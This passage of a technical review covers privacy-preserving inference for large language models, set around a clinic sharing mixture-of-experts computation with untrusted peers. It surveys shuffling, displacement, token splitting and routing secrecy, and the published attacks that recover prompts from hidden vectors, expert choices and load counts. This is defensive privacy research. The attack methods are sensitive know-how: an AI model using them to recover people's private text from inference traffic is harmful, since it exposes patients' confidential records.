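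Frequently changing the key limits how many vectors an attacker can collect under each one. But if every letter starts with the same 20-token heading, the attacker still gets 20 known pairs of original and rotated vectors from each letter, even if each uses a new rotation. The heading's original vectors are always the same because no other text comes before it.

Belikov and Fedotov avoid this weakness by mixing the tokens' vectors with one another, using a new key for every batch. An enclave arranges the hidden vectors as the rows of a matrix *H* and multiplies it by a random secret matrix *A*, so that each row of *AH* combines vectors from the whole batch. It sends *AH* to an untrusted processor, which multiplies it by its weights *W* and returns *AHW*. The enclave then applies the inverse of *A* to recover *HW*.

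Standard methods for separating mixed signals still recovered some vectors almost perfectly. Belikov and Fedotov largely prevented this by adding 5 percent random vectors, each about ten times as long as a real one. In another test, knowing 100 vectors in a batch did not help an attacker recover the rest.

The clinic would find this method hard to use with distant peers. The inverse of *A* undoes the mixing only after a linear step, and an expert applies a non-linear function between its weight matrices. The clinic would therefore have to unmix the vectors in the middle of every expert, which means at least 64 round trips per token instead of 32, or about 5 seconds per token at 80 milliseconds per trip. The clinic would also have few vectors to mix while the model generates its answer, because each new token adds only one vector per layer. Belikov and Fedotov fill their batches with requests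 from several users, but a clinic working alone would have to add random vectors and pay peers to process them.

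## Permuting, displacing and dividing the vectors

Methods with less overhead than mixing vectors in batches let the peer compute on unencrypted numbers and are meant only to make those numbers harder to read. The clinic could shuffle the numbers, shift each vector with a trained network, or give each peer only some of the tokens. Researchers have broken published versions of the first two methods, and the third protects the note only if the peers don't cooperate.

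### Computing on shuffled vectors

A permutation reorders a list. Suppose part of a hidden vector is (3, −1, 2) and the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, as the ReLU function does. The result is (3, 0, 2). If the clinic first shuffles the numbers to (2, 3, −1), the peer can do this step without knowing the original order. It returns (2, 3, 0), and the clinic undoes the shuffle to get the same (3, 0, 2).

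Many steps in a model allow this. Normalisation depends on the average and spread of the numbers, which are the same in any order. Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1, divides each number's exponential by the sum of them all, and the sum doesn't depend on the order either. Matrix multiplication does depend on it, but the clinic can shuffle the rows of the weight matrix to match. If *π* is the permutation written as a matrix, then

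(*xπ*)(*π*<sup>T</sup>*W*) = *xW*

The clinic can also shuffle the tokens, because every step except attention processes them separately.

Three systems use shuffling to speed up secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate with a secret that none of them can see. Such protocols multiply matrices fairly efficiently but are slow at non-linear functions such as softmax. The three systems therefore reveal shuffled values to one of the parties, which can then process them at normal speed.

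- PermLLM uses secure protocols for the linear steps and reveals shuffled values for the non-linear ones. For softmax and normalisation, it shuffles the numbers within each vector and then the order of the vectors. For activation functions, which treat every number separately, it can shuffle all the numbers in all the vectors together.
- STIP has a model developer, a server and a user. The developer gives the server shuffled weights and gives the user the matching permutation. The user shuffles the embeddings, and the server runs the model on them as usual.
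- Centaur has the same three parties but protects most of the attention step with secret sharing. In STIP, the permutations of the queries and keys cancel out when the server multiplies them, which exposes the real attention scores.

All three systems relied on the number of possible permutations for security. A vector of 4,096 numbers can be permuted in about 10<sup>13,019</sup> ways. *PermLLM* (2024) counts more than 2<sup>117</sup> permutations for the attention scores of a model with at least 32 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step), but acknowledges that the system has no information-theoretic proof of security.

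### Matching without undoing the shuffle

Thomas and colleagues extended their matching attack to shuffled vectors. The attacker still runs candidate tokens through the public model and checks the results against the received vectors, but compares only properties that shuffling doesn't change, so the attacker doesn't need to find the permutation.

If the clinic shuffles the numbers within each vector, the attacker sorts both vectors before comparing them. Sorting turns (3, −1, 2) and (2, 3, −1) into the same list, (−1, 2, 3). A wrong token would match only if its vector contained nearly the same 4,096 numbers. Rounding errors don't prevent a match, because sorting two vectors never increases the L1 distance between them. Sorting can also bring a wrong token's vector closer, which makes false matches somewhat more likely.

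If the clinic has shuffled the tokens, the attacker can work out their order as well. In the three-word note "patient needs insulin", only the first word's vector depends on a single word, since the others also depend on the words before them. The attacker runs each one-word text through the model and compares the result with all three received vectors. Once "patient" matches one of them, the attacker runs two-word texts that begin with "patient" and compares the results with the remaining two vectors. This takes more comparisons than the original attack but no more runs of the model.

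If a scheme shuffles both the order of the vectors and the numbers within each one, the attacker sorts each vector's numbers and checks every remaining vector. Thomas and colleagues tested each version on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000 prompts per setting.

| What the scheme shuffles | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| Order of the tokens | Essentially 100% |
| Numbers within each vector | Over 99% at earlier layers, slightly fewer at later ones |
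| Both | 99.0–99.9% for Gemma, 97.6–98.9% for Llama |

STIP and Centaur also withhold the embedding table from the server, much as the clinic would withhold a private codebook. Thomas and colleagues describe two ways around this. In many models, the output layer is the embedding table with its rows and columns swapped, and the server already has a shuffled copy of that layer. If the output layer and embedding table are different, the server can collect embeddings from the requests it receives.

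*PermLLM* sends the shuffled values to the user, who already knows the prompt, and not to the model provider, so the attack doesn't expose the prompt to anyone new. The attack would matter to a clinic that gave the user's part of the work to a peer, because the peer would then receive the shuffled values. Thomas and colleagues haven't broken the version that shuffles all the numbers in all the vectors together, but a peer can't normalise vectors or apply softmax to them in that form.

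### Why the number of permutations misled designers

The figure of 10<sup>13,019</sup> measures the work of an attacker who tries every permutation. The matching attack tries at most 128,256 tokens at each position in Llama, and usually far fewer.

STIP and Centaur give a second argument, based on distance correlation, which measures from 0 to 1 how strongly two quantities depend on each other. An earlier theorem shows that multiplying a vector by a random matrix and shuffling the result gives a vector whose distance correlation with the original is, on average, no higher than that of a single random weighted sum of the original's entries. Both papers conclude that a shuffled vector must reveal less than one number, and that nobody could rebuild the original's 4,096 entries from one number.

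Thomas and colleagues point out several errors in this reasoning. The attacker only has to recognise which candidate token produced the vector, not rebuild the vector itself. Choosing among 128,256 tokens takes about 17 bits, and one sufficiently precise number can hold that many. Thomas and colleagues also prove that a quantity with a lower distance correlation can be easier to reconstruct than one with a higher distance correlation. Finally, the theorem averages over random weights and considers one vector at a time, whereas a real model has particular weights and its attention steps link the tokens. These links let the attacker recover the tokens in order.

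An attacker who chooses the input can make nearly all the permutations irrelevant. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on KV-Cloak, a system that protects the attention keys and values a server stores for later tokens. KV-Cloak shuffles them in blocks, typically of 16 tokens, which allows about 21 trillion orders, and picks a new random order for each block. It also rotates the vectors, adds a marker to one of them and mixes them together, but it reuses the secrets for these steps across many requests.

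The attack starts with a prompt that repeats a single token, which makes all 16 value vectors in a first-layer block identical. Reordering them then changes only the marker's position, so the block has 16 possible forms instead of 21 trillion. Subtracting one form from another cancels out the repeated token and leaves only the marker's effect, from which the attacker can calculate the reused secrets. In tests on one small model, prompts of 2,048 tokens revealed all 16 forms in all 100 trials, prompts of 1,024 tokens in 60, and prompts of 512 tokens in none.

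With these secrets, Yi and colleagues recovered every token from 3,000 real user prompts on 11 models. The attack reveals which tokens are in each block but not their order, so they used a language model to arrange the tokens. On 602 of the prompts, the reconstructed text had an average semantic similarity of 0.947 to the original. When the system switched to new secrets, the old estimates recovered only 0.4 percent of tokens.

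The clinic could therefore protect against this attack by using new secrets for every request. If it reused them, someone with access to the stored blocks could email it one word repeated 2,000 times and wait for its software to process the message. Yi and colleagues found the same weakness in PermLLM and in Thomas and colleagues' implementation of token shuffling, but did not go on to recover text from them. They recommend replacing KV-Cloak with ordinary encryption, which works for stored data but not for vectors that a peer has to compute on.

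Shuffling worked much better when Thomas and colleagues combined it with a little noise. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to Gemma's input embeddings, the Rouge-L overlap between recovered and original text (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 1.00 to 0.07 for every type of shuffling they tested, and the model performed as well as before. The same noise without shuffling reduced the overlap only to 0.93. Putting one secret random vector at the start of the prompt reduced the overlap for shuffled vectors to between 0.17 and 0.19. But they tried only their own attack on these combinations and warn that an improved version might succeed.

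### Shifting vectors with a trained network

The clinic could add another vector, called a displacement, to each embedding instead of rearranging the embedding's numbers. Roopa and Roopa (2026), in *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models*, trained a network to choose displacements that hide the tokens without changing the model's answers. They used Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, and left it unchanged.

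The network has 55.6 million parameters and runs on the client. It reduces each embedding from 5,120 numbers to 1,024, processes the whole prompt in three transformer layers, and expands the result to a displacement of 5,120 numbers. The same token therefore gets different displacements in different prompts. The client sends

*Z* = *E* + *a*Δ

where *E* is the original embedding, Δ the displacement and *a* its strength, from 0 to 1. Roopa and Roopa also built in optional noise, which they switched off for the tests.

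Training mainly minimised three terms:

KL( *M*(*E*) ‖ *M*(*Z*) ) + 0.3 × max<sub>*i*</sub> |cos(*E*<sub>*i*</sub>, *Z*<sub>*i*</sub>)| + 0.1 × max<sub>*i*</sub> (‖*Z*<sub>*i*</sub>‖ − ‖*E*<sub>*i*</sub>‖)²

The first term keeps the model's predictions *M* close to those for the original embeddings. The second penalises the vector that stays closest to its original direction, and the third penalises the largest change in any vector's length.

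On 1,490 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 80.7 percent. The drop is the net result of 68 answers going from right to wrong and 45 going from wrong to right. Most of the new errors were on questions where the model had only slightly preferred the right answer. Only three of its 597 most confident correct answers changed.

Roopa and Roopa counted a token as hidden if the nearest row in the public embedding table belonged to a different token. By this measure, the network hid 59.7 percent of the tokens in 96 short prompts similar to those used in training. It hid 30.1 percent in the MMLU questions and only 13 percent in questions of 385 tokens or more. So an attacker with only the public table could read about 40 percent of the tokens in the short prompts. Reducing the strength to 0.8 almost eliminated the hiding on MMLU but still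 turned 48 right answers wrong.

### Projecting out the displacement

A simple attack then recovered all 2,794 content tokens in the same 96 prompts. It works because the displacements use only some of the available directions.

Suppose embeddings have three numbers, with "patient" at (1, 4, 2), "needs" at (5, 1, 3) and "insulin" at (2, 2, 6). The network can only change the third number. It moves "insulin" to (2, 2, 1), which is closer to the original embedding of "patient" than to that of "insulin", so looking up the nearest embedding gives the wrong word. But an attacker can run their own text through the network and subtract the original embeddings from the results. The first two numbers of every difference are zero, which reveals that only the third number changes. The attacker ignores that number and compares the first two, and (2, 2) matches only "insulin".

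Even if the displacements all lie along a sloping line rather than an axis, the attacker finds the line from the differences and removes the part of each vector that lies along it. This is called projecting out a direction, and it also works for several directions at once.

In the real network, the last step expands 1,024 numbers to 5,120, so the displacements can cover at most 1,024 directions and always leave the original embedding unchanged in the other 4,096. Roopa and Roopa found the main directions by singular value decomposition. Removing 64 of them was enough for a nearest-row lookup to identify every token, without the attacker training anything.

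Keeping the network private didn't help either. Roopa and Roopa estimated the directions from one trained version of the network and used them to attack vectors from another, recovering every content token in all 42 pairs they tested. They attribute this to the shared architecture and training method. A likely reason is that every version learned to displace vectors along directions that have little effect on the same model's answers. But some versions in the study shared a random seed or continued from the same earlier version, so the attack might work less well on a network someone else trained independently.

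The attacker needs a network of this kind and the ability to run it on chosen text. Roopa and Roopa expect that someone who only observes traffic could succeed without either, because the tokens that a simple lookup still identifies provide known pairs. They haven't shown this on Qwen3.8-27B, and a similar attempt on a smaller model recovered nothing. The transform's more basic problem for the clinic is that the host generates the answer and can read it, so a summary would reveal much of the note even if nobody could decode the input.

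### Adding a secret key

Roopa and Roopa's network has no key, so anyone with a copy can study how it behaves. *OSNIP* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method in which each user has a secret key. The network takes the key as an extra input and is trained to produce very different outputs for the same embedding under different keys. On Qwen3-32B, the method preserved the model's average accuracy on ten benchmarks, and a search of the embedding table for the ten nearest tokens never found the right one.

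The best evidence for using a key comes from tests against an attacker who knows the network's weights. Cao and colleagues compared versions of the network on Qwen3-32B. The table shows how often this attacker succeeded.

| Version | Without the right key | With the right key |
|---|---|---|
| No key | 100% | Not applicable |
| Key, but no reward for different results | 100% | 100% |
| Full method | 0% | 100% |

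Adding a key alone was useless because the network learned to ignore it. The full method stopped an attacker who had the wrong key, so it follows Kerckhoffs's principle much more closely than a scheme that relies on keeping the network private. The clinic would therefore have to protect the key as carefully as the notes.

The 0 percent figure applies to only one attack. When Cao and colleagues tried token-by-token matching, the attacker recovered between 13 and 50 percent of all tokens, depending on the model and layer. They argue that this matters little because most of the recovered tokens were common words such as "the" and "is". Excluding those words, the rate was between 5 and 18 percent. But a clinic would still have reason to worry, since a single drug name can reveal a diagnosis.

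The method also restores each vector to its original length after displacing it. As the tests of secret rotations showed, length alone can identify nearly every token in a public embedding table. Cao and colleagues tested attacks that compared whole vectors, so their results don't show whether an attacker could identify tokens by length. They also didn't test an attacker who estimates the displacement directions. If the displacements for every key lay mostly in the same few directions, an attacker could find those directions using their own keys and project them out of the clinic's vectors.

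### Giving each peer only some tokens

Shuffling and displacement both leave a peer with a vector for every token. Dividing the tokens among peers tests the fourth premise of the safety argument, that no single peer sees enough to reconstruct the input. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade*, designed a system that does this for open-weight models. It gives the peers two kinds of job. A CompNode holds the vectors for some of the tokens and does most of the computation on them. An AttnNode handles attention between two groups of tokens. At each layer:

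1. Each CompNode normalises its vectors and computes their queries, keys and values, the three sets of vectors that attention needs.
2. For every pair of groups, an AttnNode receives the queries from one group and the keys and values from the other. It computes the attention between them and returns a partial result.
3. Each CompNode combines the partial results for its tokens, runs the feed-forward network and goes on to the next layer.

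The combined result is the same as in ordinary attention, apart from rounding. Each AttnNode returns its result along with the sum of the exponentials of its attention scores, which the CompNode uses as a weight. If one AttnNode returns a result of 10 with a weight of 3, and another returns 2 with a weight of 1, the combined result is (3 × 10 + 1 × 2)/4 = 8.

In the clinic's expert-based design, nearly every token could eventually pass through each peer. Cascade avoids this by leaving each token with the same CompNode at every layer. But every CompNode then needs the weights of all the layers, so Cascade doesn't help with a model that is too large for one machine. The clinic could also divide the layers among peers, but more strangers would then see each token.

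### Choosing the groups

A peer with only some of the vectors can still try to guess the missing tokens. If it has the vectors for tokens 2 and 7, it must guess tokens 3 to 7 together and check the guess against the vector for token 7. A full search across this gap of five takes up to *V*<sup>5</sup> runs, where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. For Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, that is about 10<sup>27</sup> runs.

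Thomas and colleagues therefore give each CompNode short clusters of consecutive tokens with long gaps between them. With 12 tokens, three CompNodes and clusters of two, the first CompNode gets tokens 1, 2, 7 and 8, the second gets 3, 4, 9 and 10, and the third gets 5, 6, 11 and 12.

They suggest that a gap of three is probably already out of an attacker's reach. This seems too optimistic, because it assumes the attacker would search the whole vocabulary. If a language model again narrowed the search to about 100 tokens per position, three tokens would take about a million runs, or roughly seven hours at the speed of the original matching attack. Five would take about eight years on one machine, or a month on 100 machines. These estimates are rough, because several unknown words in a row are harder to predict than one.

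Longer gaps are much safer. With eight CompNodes and clusters of eight tokens, each CompNode has gaps of 57. An AttnNode receives two groups instead of one, so Thomas and colleagues split each group into smaller parts for the attention step.

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues also trained an attacker to fill in the missing text using one CompNode's vectors at the first layer of Gemma. The table gives the Rouge-L scores from their blog post *Cascade*.

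| Tokens per cluster | 4 CompNodes | 8 CompNodes | 12 CompNodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.701 | 0.467 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.427 | 0.290 | 0.230 |
| 8 | 0.355 | 0.222 | 0.191 |

With eight CompNodes and clusters of eight, an AttnNode scored 0.306 when each group had two parts and 0.238 when it had four.

Larger clusters make the missing text harder to guess, but they also give each peer longer phrases. At the start of the model, a CompNode receives ordinary embeddings and can match them to tokens in the public table. In the clinic's 50-token note, six peers would each get eight consecutive tokens and a seventh would get the last two. One peer might receive "started metformin, recheck HbA1c" and infer diabetes. Running the first few layers at the clinic would not prevent this, because a trained classifier can identify a token from its hidden vector alone. So Cascade may stop a single peer from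 reconstructing the whole note, but it doesn't keep the diagnosis secret.

### Speed

Thomas and colleagues compared Cascade with two systems for secure multi-party computation, MPCFormer and Puma. They ran 128 tokens through two versions of BERT, an older model that analyses text but doesn't generate it.

| Method | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | Data sent for BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 0.09 s | 0.27 s | Not applicable |
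| Cascade, 4 CompNodes | 0.59 s | 1.57 s | 0.10 GB |
| Cascade, 8 CompNodes | 0.74 s | 1.58 s | 0.20 GB |
| Puma | 33.9 s | 73.7 s | 27.2 GB |
| MPCFormer | 55.3 s | 141.2 s | 32.6 GB |

Cascade was far faster than MPCFormer and Puma but lacks their cryptographic guarantees. With two CompNodes and no further splitting, one pass through Llama-2-13B took 22.7 seconds. The test with eight CompNodes used 18 machines, fewer than the number of separate jobs, so some machines did several. In a private deployment, the clinic would have to check that no machine's jobs together gave it too much of the text.

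Distance would also slow Cascade, because the CompNodes and AttnNodes have to exchange data at every layer. In the clinic's 32-layer model, 80-millisecond round trips would again add about 2.6 seconds per generated token.

### When peers cooperate

Thomas and colleagues' security results cover only nodes acting alone. If two peers pool their vectors, they can read both sets of tokens and have smaller gaps to fill. In the 12-token example, the first CompNode alone has to guess five tokens together to reach token 7. If it cooperates with the second, only tokens 5 and 6 are missing, and they have to guess only three tokens together. By the rough estimate above, the search would take hours instead of years.

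With clusters of eight, even seven cooperating CompNodes would face a gap of nine, so matching would still be impractical. But they would hardly need matching, because they would already have read seven-eighths of a long prompt directly.

The AttnNodes make cooperation a more serious threat because they increase the number of peers that see each token. Suppose there are eight CompNodes, the clinic doesn't split the groups further, and a different random peer does each job. Every token then reaches one CompNode and 15 AttnNodes, so an attacker who runs 10 percent of the swarm sees a given token with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or about 81 percent. Splitting each group into four parts, as in the best AttnNode result above, protects the note from a single AttnNode, but it also sends each token to 64 peers. The probability then rises to 99.9 percent, and this attacker would see nearly all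 of the note.

The clinic could greatly reduce the exposure by computing attention itself. Each token's vectors would then go to only one peer, and the same attacker would see about 10 percent of the tokens on average. The clinic would have to do more of the work, and the tokens the attacker sees could still include the name of the illness.

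## Whether routing can stay secret

The third premise of the safety argument is that the routing stays hidden from the peers and reveals nothing about the input. "Routing" here covers both the routing rule, which is the router's weights and stays the same from note to note, and the routing decisions, which are the experts the router picks for the tokens of one note. The clinic can keep the rule on its own machine but can hide only part of the decisions.

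The decisions matter most if the peers can't read the vectors, since otherwise they already have the text.

### How a router picks experts

The router's matrix, *W*, has one row per expert. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routing Reveals Membership*, give the standard form. For a token's hidden vector *x*, the router computes

scores = *Wx*

and picks the *k* experts with the highest scores. Suppose *x* is (2, −1, 1), the layer has four experts, and *k* is 2.

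| Expert | Row of *W* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1) | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| B | (0, 2, 1) | 0 − 2 + 1 = −1 |
| C | (1, 1, 0) | 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 |
| D | (0, −1, 1) | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |

The router picks A and D. In many models, softmax then turns their scores of 3 and 2 into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer's output is 0.73 times A's result plus 0.27 times D's. The clinic can compute this sum itself, so it doesn't have to reveal the weights to the peers.

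### Copying the router

The routers of an unchanged open-weight model are already public, but a clinic that has trained its own may want to keep them private. Each peer knows which of its experts the clinic asked for, so peers that pool their records have a list of vectors labelled by expert. They can train a copy of the router on this list. They can also tell which two experts the router picked for a token, because the clinic sends the same vector to both.

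The choices alone can't determine *W* completely. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all of a token's scores by the same amount, so the router still picks the same experts. In the example, adding (1, 1, 1) to each row changes the scores from 3, −1, 1 and 2 to 5, 1, 3 and 4, and the router again picks A and D. Multiplying *W* by a positive number doesn't change the order of the scores either.

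Apart from that common shift and scale, enough choices do fix *W*. The router's preference between A and B flips where their scores are equal, which is where (*w*<sub>A</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>) · *x* = 0. Vectors on either side of this boundary reveal the direction of *w*<sub>A</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>, though not its length. But the differences between three experts have to add up:

(*w*<sub>A</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>) + (*w*<sub>B</sub> − *w*<sub>C</sub>) = *w*<sub>A</sub> − *w*<sub>C</sub>

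If the three directions differ, this fixes the relative lengths, just as the directions of a triangle's sides determine its shape but not its size or position. The peers need vectors close to enough of these boundaries to link all the experts.

Not knowing the shift or scale of the router's scores doesn't stop the peers from predicting which experts the clinic's router picks. A copy with the wrong shift picks the same experts and gives them the same weights, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A copy with the wrong scale still picks the same experts but gives them different weights. A secret rotation *R* wouldn't protect the clinic either, because the peers would learn *WR*<sup>T</sup>, which makes the same choices from the rotated vectors as *W* makes from the originals.

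This is a derivation, and there seem to be no published experiments in which anyone copied a router this way, so the number of vectors required is uncertain. A linear boundary in 4,096 dimensions usually takes at least several thousand examples to learn, and the clinic sends 4,096 vectors per layer after 82 notes. Peers might need fewer, since hidden vectors vary mostly along far fewer directions. A lone peer would do much worse, because it never sees the vectors that went only to other peers' experts.

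A peer with a copy of the router could work out the second expert for every vector it receives. An attacker could also run medical text through the model, find the experts that process drug names, and offer to host those experts.

The closest published design is the system in *PC-MoE* (Zhang, Ding and Low, 2025), built for parties that want to train a model together. Each party keeps its own routers and data, and the others host most of the experts. This doesn't keep all of the routing private, because once a vector reaches another party's expert, that party also runs the following layers and its own router. It passes the vector on only when its router picks an expert elsewhere.

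Zhang and colleagues argue that any one party sees only a small share of another's vectors and that each extra party makes collusion exponentially less likely. The claim about collusion fails when one attacker runs many identities. To test privacy, they tried to rebuild training text from part of the gradients. The word overlap with the original was only 2 to 8 percent, and no pairs of consecutive words were correct. But this attack did not use the labelled vectors needed to copy a router.

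### Reading text from expert choices

An attacker may need neither the router nor the vectors. *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) recovered 91.2 percent of tokens from the expert choices alone.

They used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that has 24 layers and picks 4 of 32 experts for each token at each layer. There are 35,960 possible choices per layer, which amounts to about 15 bits, or 363 bits over all the layers. The model's actual choices are less varied. The information measured in each layer adds up to 206 bits, and even that total is too high because the layers partly repeat one another. But identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes less than 18 bits.

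The attacker sees only which four experts the model picked for each token of the private text at every layer, not the scores, hidden vectors or results. The attacker also knows the tokenizer and can run the same kind of model on other text. Nuriyev and Kulp ran 100 million tokens of web text through gpt-oss-20b in passages of 32 tokens, recorded the expert choices, and trained two decoders to turn them back into text.

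- A small network that looked at each token separately got 63.1 percent right.
- A transformer that looked at the choices for all 32 tokens together got 91.2 percent right. The correct token was among its ten best guesses 94.8 percent of the time.

The gap between the decoders shows how much the surrounding words help. If the routing choices for one token fit both "insulin" and some unrelated word, the rest of the note will usually show which word is correct.

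Nuriyev and Kulp also replaced some of the expert choices with random ones, to imitate an attacker with imperfect measurements or a defender who adds noise. Recovery became less accurate as the share of random choices grew, but noise did not eliminate it. They recommend handling expert choices as carefully as the text itself.

Their results apply most directly to peers that together hold all the experts. They did not test an attacker who sees only some of the layers, or measure how accuracy changes with longer texts. They also did not try a decoder on a model other than the one it was trained on, so a clinic with privately trained routers might be harder to attack.

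A lone peer in the clinic's design sees every layer but only 4 of the 64 experts in each. Suppose the peer can follow each token from layer to layer, which is easy while the model writes its answer one token at a time. At each layer it learns whether the router picked one of its experts and, if so, which. If the choices were evenly spread and independent, this would come to about 0.8 bits per layer, or 26 bits over 32 layers. Identifying a token in the clinic's vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits. In practice, the information from different layers overlaps, so the total is lower. A lone peer may not learn enough to identify each token, but the clinic can't count on that.

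Routing records can also reveal what a model was trained on. Tan and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell if a document was in a model's fine-tuning data, given the fine-tuned model's output probabilities for the document and a record of how heavily the document used each expert. In one test with scientific papers, the attacker identified 86.9 percent of the training documents from the output probabilities alone, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Adding the routing record raised this to 95.3 percent. Across three models and three kinds of text, the gain ranged from 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points.

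The routing record helped an attacker even when fine-tuning left the routers unchanged, because training changes the hidden vectors and the router's choices depend on them. A clinic that trained a model on its patients' notes therefore couldn't avoid this leak by using the public routers. Adding noise to the records reduced the extra leakage only to the extent that it made the records less accurate.

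### Encrypted vectors, visible destinations

Encrypting the vectors does not hide where the clinic sends them. *CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) measures this leak in a system very close to the clinic's design. The client keeps the embedding table, the attention steps and the routers of a 15.1-billion-parameter DNA model. Untrusted servers hold the experts, which make up 95.8 percent of the parameters.

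Without encryption, a server with a single expert could identify up to 99.8 percent of the DNA tokens it received at the first layer, and 42 to 74 percent at the later layers tested. With encryption, it did no better than always guessing the most common token. But the servers still had to know how many tokens each expert would process. From these counts alone, a simple classifier identified which of 16 organisms a 1,024-token sequence came from 54.9 percent of the time, compared with 6.25 percent by chance. For 4,096-token sequences, it was right 78.8 percent of the time.

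Yang and Liu tested two ways of padding the counts with empty places. The first raised every expert in a layer to the count of the busiest one, which reveals only one number per layer. This reduced the classifier's accuracy on the shorter sequences to 8.9 percent and made the servers process 1.38 times as many places. On the longer sequences, accuracy was still 23.3 percent. The second made the counts completely independent of the input, which reduced accuracy to chance but required the servers to process 2.71 times as many places.

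Text probably leaks in a similar way. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *CryptoMoE* that two of the 64 experts in one layer of the language model DeepSeekMoE received unusually many tokens from mathematical questions but not from general ones. If some experts similarly receive more tokens from text about oncology or psychiatry, their token counts could reveal which kind of clinic letter the model is processing.

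Padding would require more computation in the clinic's model because it has 64 experts per layer instead of 8. Its 50-token note produces 100 expert jobs at each layer. If the busiest expert had 8 of them, padding all 64 experts to 8 jobs each would bring the total to 512. When the model generates the answer, it processes one new token at a time, so the count for each expert is either 0 or 1. Nuriyev and Kulp used this same information to recover text.

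### The price of contacting every expert

The clinic could hide its choices by sending every token to every expert and ignoring the results it doesn't need. For a model such as DeepSeekMoE, which picks 6 of 64 experts, this takes about 10.7 times as much expert computation (64/6). Zhou and colleagues measured the overhead for one layer in an encrypted system with a client and a server. The table's first two rows compare visible routing with running every expert, and the last row shows their method.

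| Method | Time per token, local network | Time per token, 40 ms delay | Data per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the 6 chosen experts, routing visible | 1.22 s | 6.55 s | 31.3 MB |
| Run all 64 experts | 4.43 s | 20.52 s | 310.9 MB |
| Give every expert the same number of tokens | 1.06 s | 9.40 s | 71.9 MB |

Encryption accounts for most of these amounts. Running all the experts multiplied the data by 9.9, close to the ratio of 10.7, but it multiplied the time by only 3 to 4.

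The clinic's design picks only 2 of 64 experts. If the clinic instead sent each vector to all 16 peers, it would get back 64 results instead of 2, and the peers would do 32 times as much work. The clinic would need the results separately, since asking a peer to weight and combine them would reveal which ones counted. Even without encryption, at about 4 KB per vector, traffic for the 50-token note would rise from about 26 MB to 520 MB. The clinic would also have to wait for the slowest of the 16 peers at every layer.

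Worse, if the peers can read the vectors, contacting every expert gives each peer the whole note at every layer. The clinic would protect the third premise but give up the fourth, that no single peer sees enough to reconstruct the input.

Dummy requests would avoid this conflict. The clinic would send the real vector only to the two chosen experts and a decoy to each of the other 62. A peer could easily recognise random numbers as decoys, so the clinic would need convincing hidden vectors, such as ones from other medical texts. Encryption makes decoys much simpler, because a peer can't tell an encrypted row of zeros from an encrypted token. Dummy requests still use about as many resources as sending the real vector to every expert, unless the clinic sends fewer of them and accepts that some of the routing pattern will leak.

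### Fixed loads

The method in the last row of the table, which Zhou and colleagues call balanced expert routing, gives every expert exactly *t* tokens whatever the input is. If the router picks an expert for fewer than *t* tokens, the system fills the remaining places with dummy tokens. If it picks an expert for more, the system keeps the *t* with the highest router scores, and the rest continue without that expert's contribution.

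Each expert usually gets *t* places, where *t* is twice the average load, or 2*mk*/*n* for *m* tokens, *k* choices per token and *n* experts. With 640 tokens and DeepSeekMoE, which uses 6 of 64 experts per token, the average load is 60, so each expert gets 120 places. Across eight reasoning tests, the model's average accuracy fell only from 62.2 to 61.8 percent. It fell to 57.9 percent when the system ignored tokens' scores in choosing which to drop.

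Zhou and colleagues warn that the method works less well for inputs shorter than 64 tokens, because the loads are too uneven. The clinic's note is shorter than that. Its average load is 50 × 2/64, or about 1.6 tokens, so each expert would get 3 places. If the router picked one expert for 8 tokens, 5 of them, possibly including the name of the illness, would not get a place.

Fixed loads save nothing when the model is generating the answer, because the router could pick any of the 64 experts for the next token. Each expert therefore needs at least one place, so the clinic must again contact all of them.

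### Choosing an expert under encryption

A server that holds all the experts can run the right one without learning which it is. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues) does this by having the server combine the experts' weights before using them.

Suppose there are two experts, each with a single weight, 5 for the first and 9 for the second. To select the second, the server receives an encrypted 0 and an encrypted 1. It multiplies each weight by the matching number and adds the results, 0 × 5 + 1 × 9 = 9. Because the numbers stay encrypted throughout, the server gets an encrypted 9 without learning which expert it came from. It then runs this one encrypted expert on the encrypted vector. In *SecMoE*, the client and server first compute the selection together, so neither has to see it in plaintext.

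The server still has to process every expert's weights, but it doesn't have to run every expert. For an eight-token input to a model with 128 experts per layer, Shen and colleagues' method needed 12.1 minutes and 2.9 GB of traffic, compared with 32.3 minutes and 19.1 GB for an earlier system that ran all the experts. The method picks one expert per token, so the clinic's model would need an extended version. It also assumes that both sides follow the protocol.

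The larger obstacle is that the clinic's experts are on different machines. Encrypted selection could hide which of a peer's four experts is running, but not that the clinic contacted that peer. Hiding the contact too would require every peer to hold all the experts or take part in every request. The peers lack the memory for the first option, and the second again uses as many resources as contacting every peer.

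The same idea works for choosing among complete models. *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) uses a router to pick one of three versions of BERT. The client splits its input between two servers so that neither can read it alone. The servers run the router together on these parts, keep its answer split between them, and retrieve the chosen model without learning which one it is. The choice stays secret only if the two servers don't collude.

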